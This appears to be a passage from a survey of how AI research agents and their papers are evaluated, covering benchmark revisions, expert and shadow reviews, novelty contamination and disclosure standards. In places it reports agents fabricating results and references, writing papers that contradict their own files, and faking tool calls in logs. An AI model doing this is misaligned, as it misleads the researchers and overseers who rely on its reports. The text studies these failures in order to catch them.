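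For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's post gives Astra's scores on both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses, but no Provider Adapter score for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cost may discourage rerunning models on a second harness, since Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000.

METR did a more complete comparison when it changed its task suite and its evaluation software together. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its time horizons, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Some of the old tasks had been confusing or easy to game, and others had scoring errors. For three models, METR published horizons for every combination of tasks and software, here in minutes:

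| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks added 22 minutes with the old software but 41 with the new. Some of that difference is probably noise, because the confidence intervals are wide. METR concludes that the software accounts for a fairly small part of the overall change.

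The new tasks also made the trend steeper. Time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. A bridge that used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have missed this change because that model's estimate barely moved. A bridge therefore needs both weak and strong systems.

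METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. For the trend since 2019, it combined the new estimates with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the doubling time stayed at 196 days. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody knows how those three models would perform on the new tasks.

A correction to the statistics can change a trend even if the tasks and runs stay the same. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a fix to its curve-fitting that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. If a horizon quadruples in a year, it doubles every 183 days. Lowering only the last value by 20% lengthens the doubling time to about 218 days.

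On 20 November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results relevant to automating AI research. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. A trend line joining such results to the older ones would span both a change of tasks and a switch from automatic to human grading.

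### When an agent's search spans a revision

A benchmark may change while a research agent is using it, especially if the agent runs for months. Suppose the agent keeps an edit only if the score beats the previous best, which is 60%. The maintainers then correct some faulty tests, which raises every candidate's score by 5 points. The agent's next edit makes its program 2 points worse, but the program still scores 63%, so the agent keeps the edit and records an improvement.

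If the revision makes the tests stricter and lowers every score by 5 points, the agent will reject an edit that improves its program by 3 points, because the new score is 58% and the score recorded before the revision was 60%. It will keep rejecting useful edits until one gains more than 5 points. To someone reading the log, the agent would seem to have run out of ideas.

Both errors are easy to avoid if someone notices the change. The evaluator can use one version for the whole run, or rescore the current best program on the new version before continuing the search. Outside software can also change a benchmark, as it did with Terminal-Bench, so rescoring an unchanged program at regular intervals is useful in long runs. If its score moves by more than chance would explain, the benchmark has probably changed.

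### The case for repairing a benchmark

Leaving a benchmark unchanged avoids version effects but also preserves its errors. These errors do little harm while all models score far below the maximum, because they affect every model in roughly similar ways. That may be why the repairs to FrontierMath left the rankings largely unchanged. Near the maximum, models have solved most of the sound problems, so the remaining differences in their scores depend heavily on which models happen to pass the faulty ones. SWE-bench Verified had probably reached that stage by February 2026.

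METR acknowledges that its new suite measures a slightly different quantity but considers the better tasks worth the change. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old one, which were too few to measure the strongest models well. The upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

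Maintainers can make a repair easier to interpret by keeping the old version available, as Epoch AI does with the first version of FrontierMath. The choice of tasks to check also matters, because an audit that starts from failed attempts finds mostly errors that make scores too low. Correcting those errors will raise scores even if an equal number of lenient tests remain. Checking a random sample of passed tasks as well would show whether the repaired benchmark has become too lenient.

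## Expert review of complete AI-generated studies

Even a repaired benchmark relies on a fixed test and a scoring rule. Experts can judge a whole study without either, so there is no answer key to leak or grading script to exploit. They can also object to faults that no benchmark measures, such as a pointless research question or a conclusion that goes beyond the results. But experts disagree, rarely check the code and have time for only a few papers.

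### Acceptance at a conference

Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two such attempts. The developers of The AI Scientist v2 entered three of its manuscripts in double-blind review at ICLR 2025. One was accepted as a workshop paper, and they then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reports that ACL, a computational linguistics conference, accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

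Luck plays a large part in acceptance decisions. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer who can generate papers cheaply can take advantage of this by submitting many. If each paper has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 gets in. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many papers the developer submitted, and even that number leaves out drafts discarded before submission.

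Conference reviewers also work mainly from the manuscript. NeurIPS asks them to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. Reviewers would probably miss overlap between training and test data, or undisclosed data replacement like that found by Luo and colleagues.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues tried a different method, which they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet. The paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

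They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The "Personas" paper asked whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. The "TabPFN" paper asked for an alarm that detects when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data but ignores harmless changes. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, additional credit for GPUs, and access to the open web. They could also get feedback from several AI reviewers.

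David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the Personas result, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN result:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

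Nguyen mainly objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Africa found the choice of traits and data arbitrary. Both thought the writing was very hard to follow, but they were impressed by the literature reviews and the agents' ability to run hundreds of GPU hours of experiments. They also said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas.

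*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay published by AI as Normal Technology and written by members of the team, reports that the team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs. The logs show that both agents cut their exploration short after a promising start. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never resumed its search for a working detector, although it had 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The task may have encouraged this behaviour, because it required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had failed.

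### How much two rejections show

Nobody had published the answers to these questions, so the language model could not have read them in training and the agent could not look them up. This rules out direct and derivative contamination, and most acquired contamination. Information can still enter through the brief. The original authors tried not to hint at a solution, but the TabPFN brief listed four properties of such models that a good detector should exploit. Some of the signals the agent tested, such as gradients, seem to follow from that list. Nguyen wrote in his review that, in his experience, these signals don't work, so the brief may have misled the agent more than it helped.

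Contamination would make an agent look better, so it can't explain two rejections. The protection will matter more if a later agent succeeds.

Reviewer bias is a greater threat to this result. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already spent months on his own approach. Africa remarked that the agent's paper "misses the point of our paper", though he said he wouldn't put this in a real review. A reviewer who thinks this way could undervalue a good answer to the same question if it took a different approach.

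The bias probably didn't change the outcome here. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which is enough for rejection without review. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and its reviews contained many of the human experts' objections. One was that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove that no statistic would work. This agreement is limited support, because the AI reviewer might have rejected any paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good paper to test it on.

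A stronger check would be to give outside experts an agent's paper and a human paper on the same question without revealing which is which. The agent's poor writing might reveal which paper it wrote, but the experts would have no approach of their own to defend.

Two cases are also too few to tell us much about the success rate. An agent that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time, and one that succeeded three times in four would do so about 6% of the time. The logs are more informative because both agents failed in similar ways, as did GPT-5.6 Sol when the team repeated the TabPFN task with it in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. That agent managed its budget differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, but it also ran experiments that were too small and made no novel contribution.

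The logs can be interpreted in different ways. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI research will soon escape human control, and the wider group disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on early conclusions. Before the experiment, the median estimate among 12 collaborators was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

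A shadow evaluation also goes out of date quickly. The Personas paper is now public, so future models may have been trained on it, and each new round needs new questions. If an agent succeeds next year, it may be more capable than earlier agents, or its question may just have been easier. Running an older agent on the new question would help to separate these explanations, much as a bridge does between versions of a benchmark.

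### Withholding a method that is already public

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, built research tasks from published papers. They chose five papers that had earned special recognition at the 2025 ICML, ICLR and ACL conferences. From each paper's code, they removed the new method and kept the data, the earlier methods and the scoring scripts. The agent's job is to invent something that beats the earlier methods. Its score relative to the original paper is

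normalised performance = agent's score / withheld method's score

so a value of 1 means that the agent matched the human researchers. The team put each withheld method back to check that the code reproduced the published scores, and people checked that the remaining files gave no hint of it.

An agent using GPT-5 beat the supplied earlier methods in only one of 15 runs, by 11.5%. That run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, also beat the withheld method. On average, the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks, which are mostly different data sets or settings. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

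Program-based scoring removes the reviewer's taste from the result but brings back some familiar problems. The agent can call the grading script during the run, so a long search could overfit the test data. The withheld methods are also public. Garikaparthi and colleagues selected papers that appeared "likely after" the knowledge cutoffs of widely used models. Three of the five are from ICLR, which posts submissions online months before the conference, so the gap between the cutoffs and the papers' release was probably narrower than the conference dates suggest.

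This protection, like ResearchBench's date split, weakens with each generation of models. A model trained on data from 2026 could reproduce a withheld method from memory and score about 1 without inventing anything. The grader could not distinguish this from a genuine discovery, and the log might not show it either. Replacing the tasks with newer ones takes considerable work. The team used a language model and filters to narrow 1,387 papers to 90, but then had to select and clean up the final five by hand.

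In the natural sciences, Ahmed and co-authors used a method that falls between these two designs. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it, experts grade an agent's full paper against a published original written by someone else. The graders have less reason to prefer the original approach, but the agent's model may have been trained on the original paper.

### Reviewing the manuscript or the files behind it

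In all of these designs, the reviewer still has to decide how far to trust the reported results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of manuscripts alone with reviews that also covered the code and logs. In its system, ResearchArena, three agents each worked on 13 computer science topics three times, producing 117 papers in total.

The researchers used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that scores papers from 0 to 10, for the manuscript-only review. All three agents examined every paper together with its files for the other review. Two of the researchers then checked each paper by hand to see whether its numbers matched the files and whether its references were real.

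| Agent and model | Score, manuscript only | Score, with files | Paper contradicts files | Faulty references | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Faulty references include real papers with wrong details as well as papers that don't exist.

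Claude Code seemed to match human researchers when judged on the manuscripts alone. The same tool gave an average of 5.59 to 100 papers that ICLR had accepted in 2025 and 5.34 to 100 that it had rejected. These averages are so close that the tool can hardly distinguish good papers from bad. If its scores follow a bell curve, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. Human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points between the two groups, although this comparison favours the humans because their scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted. In the shadow evaluations, the tool had recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that Africa and Nguyen later rejected.

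The lower scores in the second column don't measure the effect of the files alone, because the reviewers changed too. Luo and colleagues' auditing experiment is better evidence that logs and code help, because it kept the same reviewer. ResearchArena also has no human comparison for the second column, and the ICLR papers' scores might have dropped too if the agents had inspected the code behind them.

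Scores by topic give some further evidence that manuscript-only reviews reward presentation. Kimi Code's papers on topics that needed GPUs scored 0.2 points higher than its other papers when the reviewer saw only the manuscript, but 0.5 points lower when reviewers saw the files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write polished papers in popular fields such as computer vision, but that the experiments in those fields are harder to run correctly.

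They conclude that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference. That verdict apparently rests on their own judgement, because a few papers passed the threshold in the reviews with files. Their manual inspection is more convincing on fabrication, because anyone can compare a reported number with the results file.

Fabrication seems to depend heavily on the agent. In the shadow evaluations, which used a newer Claude model, the team found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to check its helpers' work, caught all five. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a less reassuring study in which ten of 37 AI-written manuscripts passed automated review, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

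### Rigour and novelty in the 936-agent study

The project in which 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed one another's work also compared AI papers with human ones. The agents belonged to 35 laboratories and worked from August to November 2026. People chose the broad topics and budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses and experiments.

Times Higher Education reports that the agents' papers beat recent human preprints on rigour in a blind comparison. The judges, however, were two AI systems, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). They rated 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human ones out of 10:

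| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Fit between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The ratings for rigour need the same caution as the manuscript-only scores in ResearchArena, because the judges worked from the text. The study itself found that, when evaluation relied on the text, agents often overlooked errors in the code and overstated null findings. According to Soha's Vietnamese report *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), when someone reran the code and examined the data to test important review comments, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases. The report does not make clear whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers', but in either case people who had read only the text would often have been wrong. All 156 cases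 had already attracted important comments, so the same problem may not affect half of all 936 studies.

The agents tended to study small open models and to make minor variations on existing benchmarks. Such a variation usually has the same faults as the original. If a benchmark's questions are already in the models' training data, a version with a new prompt or an extra condition will probably be contaminated too, so 50 papers on such versions would be much weaker evidence than 50 independent tests.

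The AI judges rated the agents' papers only 0.4 points below the human papers for novelty, but the study reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. The judges evidently gave fairly high novelty scores to many papers that introduced none of these. It is also uncertain how much of the novelty in the agents' papers came from the agents, because the laboratories reported their own level of human involvement and nobody fully verified it.

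### When a new finding may be an old one

Contamination of novelty occurs when an agent presents a correct finding as new although it read the finding in training, came across it during the run or received it from a user.

Human experts can misjudge novelty too. In a 2024 experiment reported in New Atlas' *AIs generate more novel and exciting research ideas than human experts*, 49 researchers and a language model wrote research ideas on seven topics. Another 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing their origin and rated the AI's ideas more novel on average. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that when experts later carried out the ideas, the AI's advantage disappeared and reviewers rated the projects based on human ideas higher. A high novelty rating shows that an idea was new to a few reviewers, who may not know an obscure paper in the model's training data.

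A specialist is more likely to recognise the source. In the TabPFN review, Nguyen noted that the agent's proposed test was either identical to a method by Guillory and co-authors or part of one by Pouget and co-authors. He could not tell which, because the agent's paper described the test in two incompatible ways. The test was not original, but the agent did not clearly fail to credit its source, since it named the method whose statistical test it used.

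Users can also supply part of an idea without noticing. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* describes how one of the three top papers at a 2025 conference for AI-written research began. Silvia Terragni, an engineer at Upwork, told ChatGPT about her company's problems and asked for paper ideas. ChatGPT proposed the winning idea, but Terragni's input included her knowledge of which problems mattered. At the same event, an expert said the papers she had seen were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important".

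A dispute over an enzyme system shows how much can depend on such inputs. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

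The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic's statement that Claude "helped" allows for earlier human work, and the group's statement doesn't establish that its findings influenced the work Anthropic announced. Claude might have reached the result from other evidence, or it might have repeated what the group had told it. The enzyme system is real in both cases, but the announcement would be good evidence of Claude's ability to make discoveries only in the first.

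Dated records could help clarify what Claude contributed if they showed what the group gave it, whether that material was available in the work behind the announcement, and which conclusions the group had already reached. If Claude received raw measurements and drew a conclusion the group had missed, it made a real contribution. If the conclusion was already in the group's messages and Claude had access to them, the case for an independent discovery would be weak.

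### What a novelty check can establish

A literature search can disprove a claim of novelty by finding one earlier paper with the same result, but it can't prove the claim. Africa said that one of the Personas agent's findings was new as far as he could tell. The agent had found that training a model on the style of harmful answers didn't make it give harmful answers more generally.

When a search finds no earlier version of a paper, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the search would find one if it existed. Suppose 30% of a system's papers repeat earlier work, and a search detects 80% of these without raising false alarms. About 8% of the papers that pass will still be repeats. If the search detects only half of the repeats, because the earlier work uses different terms or is hard to find, the share rises to about 18%. A search of published papers also can't find results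 that researchers have shared only in private, as the Copenhagen group's work shows.

A match with an earlier paper doesn't prove copying, because a model can reach the same finding independently, as two researchers can. If the earlier paper appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the model didn't learn the finding from that paper in training, though it may have found the paper online or seen an earlier draft. Reviewers can check the run record for what the agent retrieved and what the user supplied, but not for what the model remembered.

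These limits also make it hard to measure how often AI-written papers copy without acknowledgement. ResearchArena's inspectors could have estimated a rate from their 117 papers, but they left novelty out because they considered it too subjective. A credible estimate would require specialists to search for sources behind a random sample of AI papers and a sample of human papers on similar topics, without knowing which were which. Without the human sample, a rate of 20% could mean that agents copy unusually often or that papers in the field often repeat earlier work.

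To check whether an important finding depended on a suspected source, an evaluator can rerun the task without that source, using a model whose training data ends before the source appeared. If the agent reaches the same finding again, it didn't need the source. A failure is harder to interpret, because an older model may be less capable and even the same agent may not make a difficult discovery twice.

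## Surveys of what evaluation reports disclose

Most readers of a benchmark score never see the run record and can't ask an expert to review the study, so they depend on the published report to learn how the evaluators obtained the score. Several surveys have counted how often such reports give the details readers need.

### An audit of 41 documents

Angulo and colleagues, who proposed the five routes of contamination, also audited how often published documents address them. They registered the design and their predictions before coding any documents. The sample had 12 system cards (developers' reports on their own models), 20 benchmark papers and nine reports by outside evaluators. They drew the benchmark papers at random from 135 that had passed a title filter. The system cards and outside reports came from seven organisations.

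Two coders who had not helped to design the scheme worked through the documents separately. In each one, they looked only at the first capability score in the main text, even if the document described a later evaluation better, because the aim was to measure typical practice. For each of eight items, they noted whether the document stated it in full, mentioned it without the required detail or left it out. One of the researchers, who had coded nothing, then settled the disputes. After three exclusions, 38 documents remained:

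| Item | Stated in full | At least mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Results for subgroups | 39% | 58% |
| Evaluation effort | 13% | 92% |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% |
| Regeneration of test items | 11% | 50% |

Evaluation effort covers the harness and its version, the budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them. A full statement had to identify the harness and give at least two of the other details. The row on acquired contamination covers only the 21 documents in which the system could access information outside its weights, so the 5% in that row represents one document. No document addressed all five routes.

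None of the 12 system cards stated any item in full. Four of the 19 benchmark papers reported effort and no system card did, although Angulo and colleagues had predicted that system cards would report it more often. They suggest that a system card has little room to describe the method behind each evaluation because it covers dozens of them.

### How far the coders agreed

Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

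κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the coders would agree if each assigned codes at random but at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Angulo and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between "in full" and "absent" more heavily than one between "in full" and "mentioned".

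On the 29 documents that both coders included after a training round, the median kappa across the eight items was 0.21. Average observed agreement was 0.759 and average expected agreement was 0.693, which gives a kappa of 0.066/0.307, or about 0.21. So the coders agreed fairly often, but chance could have produced most of that agreement.

Kappa can also be low because one code is very common. The coders gave the same code for derivative contamination 79% of the time, but kappa was 0.00 because almost every code was "absent". Angulo and colleagues had therefore registered a second measure, AC2, which is less sensitive to this problem, with a threshold of 0.6. Subgroup results (0.43) and acquired contamination (0.50) scored below it, so the rates for these two items are uncertain. Full reporting ranges from 14% to 51% for subgroup results and from 0% to 45% for acquired contamination, depending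 on how the coders' disagreements are settled.

Many of the coders' disputes were about the coding rules. Ten of the 18 disputes that remained on acquired contamination were about whether the item applied to the evaluation. The coders also chose different evaluations as the first capability score in ten of 35 documents, so some of their disagreements may come from coding different scores.

One coder recoded five documents and reached a kappa of 0.84 with the earlier codes. Five documents are too few for a useful kappa on each item, so this figure presumably pools all eight items. It may be fairer to compare it with the two coders' pooled kappa of 0.46 than with 0.21, though the difference is still large.

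Five documents (13%) were counted as fully disclosing evaluation effort, but this rate is uncertain. The two coders disagreed about whether to accept the description of the harness in another 11, and the adjudicator counted all 11 as partial. Counting them as full would have raised the rate to 42%, so it is safer to conclude only that most documents don't state the effort in full.

The finding that no document addressed all five routes is much more robust. Even if every dispute had been resolved in favor of the higher code, none of the documents that both coders included would have counted as fully addressing derivative contamination.

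### A record that belongs to the score

Angulo and colleagues propose that every published score come with a short record with four fields: results by subgroup, evaluation effort, contamination controls, and whether the test items were or could be regenerated. Under contamination controls, the evaluator marks each of the five routes as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable.

"Unknown" is a valid entry because outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data. If the form accepted only yes or no, an evaluator who didn't know would have to guess or leave a blank, and a blank could also mean that nobody had considered the question. The evaluator also states whether nobody could check, nobody did check, or the answer is confidential. This reason matters because evaluators can test for distributional contamination and read their own logs without the provider's help. An "unknown"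 for acquired contamination therefore usually means the evaluator didn't look.

Each score, rather than each benchmark, has its own contamination record because acquired contamination depends on the run. In an example from clinical genomics, Angulo and colleagues describe a run with network access turned off and the transcripts reviewed. Under their rules, the entry is still "unknown" because nobody monitored from outside whether the isolation held.

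### What an automated study needs to add

The four fields describe how someone evaluated a system but not the search that produced a research finding. The effort field includes the harness version and the number of evaluation attempts, but no field records discarded experiments or the grader's version. Angulo and colleagues leave the scorer's integrity to a separate record.

In the invented example below, an agent runs 300 experiments on the complaint classifier and reports that accuracy on 4,000 test complaints rose from 84% to 86%. The last five rows add to the four-field record.

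| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subgroups | English (3,400 complaints): +2.3 points. Spanish (600): +0.3 points. |
| Effort | Named model, harness 2.1, 48 hours on one GPU, one run of the agent |
| Direct contamination | Unknown: the labels are public and the model's training data is secret |
| Derivative contamination | Unknown: nobody checked whether published replies to the complaints reveal their topics |
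| Temporal contamination | Not applicable: no later event decides a topic |
| Distributional contamination | Not controlled: no test on reworded complaints |
| Acquired contamination | Unknown: network off and log reviewed, but no outside monitoring |
| Regeneration | Fixed test set, no procedure for making new items |
| Experiments tried | 300 started, 281 finished |
| Use of each data set | Validation data scored 281 times; test data scored for six finalists, after the search |
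| When metric and data were fixed | Before the first experiment |
| Results left out of the paper | The other five finalists, with gains of 0.4 to 1.6 points |
| Versions | Grader 1.2 throughout; harness changed from 2.0 to 2.1 after experiment 180, and the original classifier scored 84% on both |

How strongly a two-point gain suggests progress depends on how many candidates the agent scored on the test data. If no candidate is truly better than the original classifier and their errors are independent, the best of six would still appear about 0.7 points better on average, and the best of 300 about 1.7 points better. A two-point gain is therefore reasonable evidence of progress if the agent scored six finalists, but very weak evidence if it scored all 300 candidates and reported the best one.

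The omitted results also tell readers things they couldn't learn from "86%" alone. All six finalists improved, so the winner probably wasn't just lucky, although an unlucky score for the original classifier would make every finalist look better. The subgroup row shows that the gain is almost entirely in English.

Ding and colleagues' checklist for research agents includes the number of attempts and the rule for selecting a result, the random seeds or execution traces, and the points at which people intervened. Of the 24 runnable systems they coded, 83% released code and 67% disclosed how they selected results, but only 38% released seeds or traces. The 67% is approximate, because a second coder who read only the abstracts of ten systems agreed with the first on just 60% of the selection codes. The checklist also includes timestamped registration of hypotheses, but Ding and colleagues didn't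 measure how common this is.

### Other reporting standards

The audit scheme in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) is the standard that comes closest to supplying the missing version numbers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began it after they found two reports of the same model on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points and could not work out why. The scheme covers the benchmark and grader versions, the harness, the model settings and run date, the cost, and a count of failures by type. The run date matters because providers can change the model behind a name without notice. The cost helps readers distinguish a single attempt from the best of a thousand.

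Eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 for disclosure on a scale from 0 to 1, while four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the agent benchmark papers gave the cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring, and some zeros were judgement calls. For example, the original SWE-bench paper received 0 for its harness partly because it tested models without an agent harness.

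McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) designed STREAM, presented in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It is more detailed on effort and statistics. Under STREAM, a report should give the exact model version, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, and should state which results would have falsified the conclusion and whether the evaluators registered those in advance. The last item would be useful for automated studies, where an agent can easily find an explanation for any result. But STREAM has no criterion for contamination, as Angulo and colleagues point out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared STREAM with three developers' model reports published before it.

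*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers records from existing databases and marks what is missing, so evaluators do not have to fill in another form. Across about 102,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. Some of these settings may be in the original reports but not in the databases. Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

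The *Evaluation Cards* framework lists contamination among the things to settle before a run. Angulo and colleagues object that this is too early to settle acquired contamination.

### Conference rules

Publication rules mostly cover AI use in writing. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a policy on disclosing AI use. The four major societies behind many of these conferences (AAAI, ACL, ACM and IEEE) also had one each, but none specified which details authors should give.

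The details authors volunteer are often not the most relevant ones. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 researchers, who considered disclosure most necessary when AI generates synthetic data, develops theory or proposes hypotheses. They also considered it more necessary when people contribute little. Yet in 13,867 disclosure statements from two conferences, the most commonly disclosed uses were polishing text and editing code. Among submissions to ICLR 2026, 64% included a statement, and in 77% of those statements the authors did not declare responsibility for the AI-assisted work.

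Individual conferences have gone further. ICLR's 2026 policy requires disclosure and attaches consequences to falsehoods generated by a language model. NeurIPS (2026) requires position papers to be substantially human-written. That rule suits essays, but a similar rule for experimental papers would not cover a study that an agent ran and a person wrote up. The general NeurIPS policy of 2025 comes closer to covering such studies, because it says authors should describe a language model in the experimental setup if it is an important part of the method.

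ICML has a rule against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. The rule treats all of an author's submissions to ICML 2026 as prior work. This should discourage people from having an agent write 20 similar papers in the hope that one gets in, but it doesn't reveal how many experiments or unsubmitted drafts lie behind a single paper.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes that venues require a card describing the literature available to an AI system. The card would state how the system handles retracted papers and whether AI-generated papers can return to its sources as if they were independent evidence. It would also give a figure for null results:

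null-result coverage = negative or failed claims in the collection / all empirical claims in the collection

If the figure were low, reviewers would know that the agent may have proposed an idea because it had never seen the failed attempts. The developer could calculate this figure for a collection that the agent searches, but only the provider could calculate it for the training data of a closed model.

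### Objections to more disclosure

Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that their form makes missing claims conspicuous but can't prevent false ones, and that someone could write "controlled" for all five routes without evidence. Readers can't tell a false entry from a true one by the form alone. Logs and code make such claims easier to check, as Luo and colleagues showed in an auditing experiment, but an agent may be able to alter its own log. According to Angulo and colleagues, investigators of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they studied contained deliberately faked tool calls. Counts of experiments and test queries are therefore more trustworthy if they come from a scoring server that the agent can't modify.

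Publishing a full log can also do harm. The complaint study's log might contain customers' names, and a log that includes test complaints with their labels would give future models the answers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers withhold sensitive details from the public, show them to an independent third party, and publish that party's statement. Evaluators of research agents could do the same with logs and still publish the counts and versions, which reveal very little about individual items.

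The cost falls hardest on small groups. A large developer can pay for outside monitoring and a third-party review, but a doctoral student with one GPU may not be able to. Small groups also depend on the model's provider for several contamination entries, so their records would contain more "unknowns". Reuel and colleagues warn that manually completed forms duplicate work and that researchers have rarely adopted them.

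Most of the additions for automated studies should take little work, because a harness can automatically count experiments, log each use of a data set and record version numbers. Contamination checks need more effort. Nobody has yet tested how long authors need to complete the four-field record or whether readers understand it. Angulo and colleagues plan to study completion time next.
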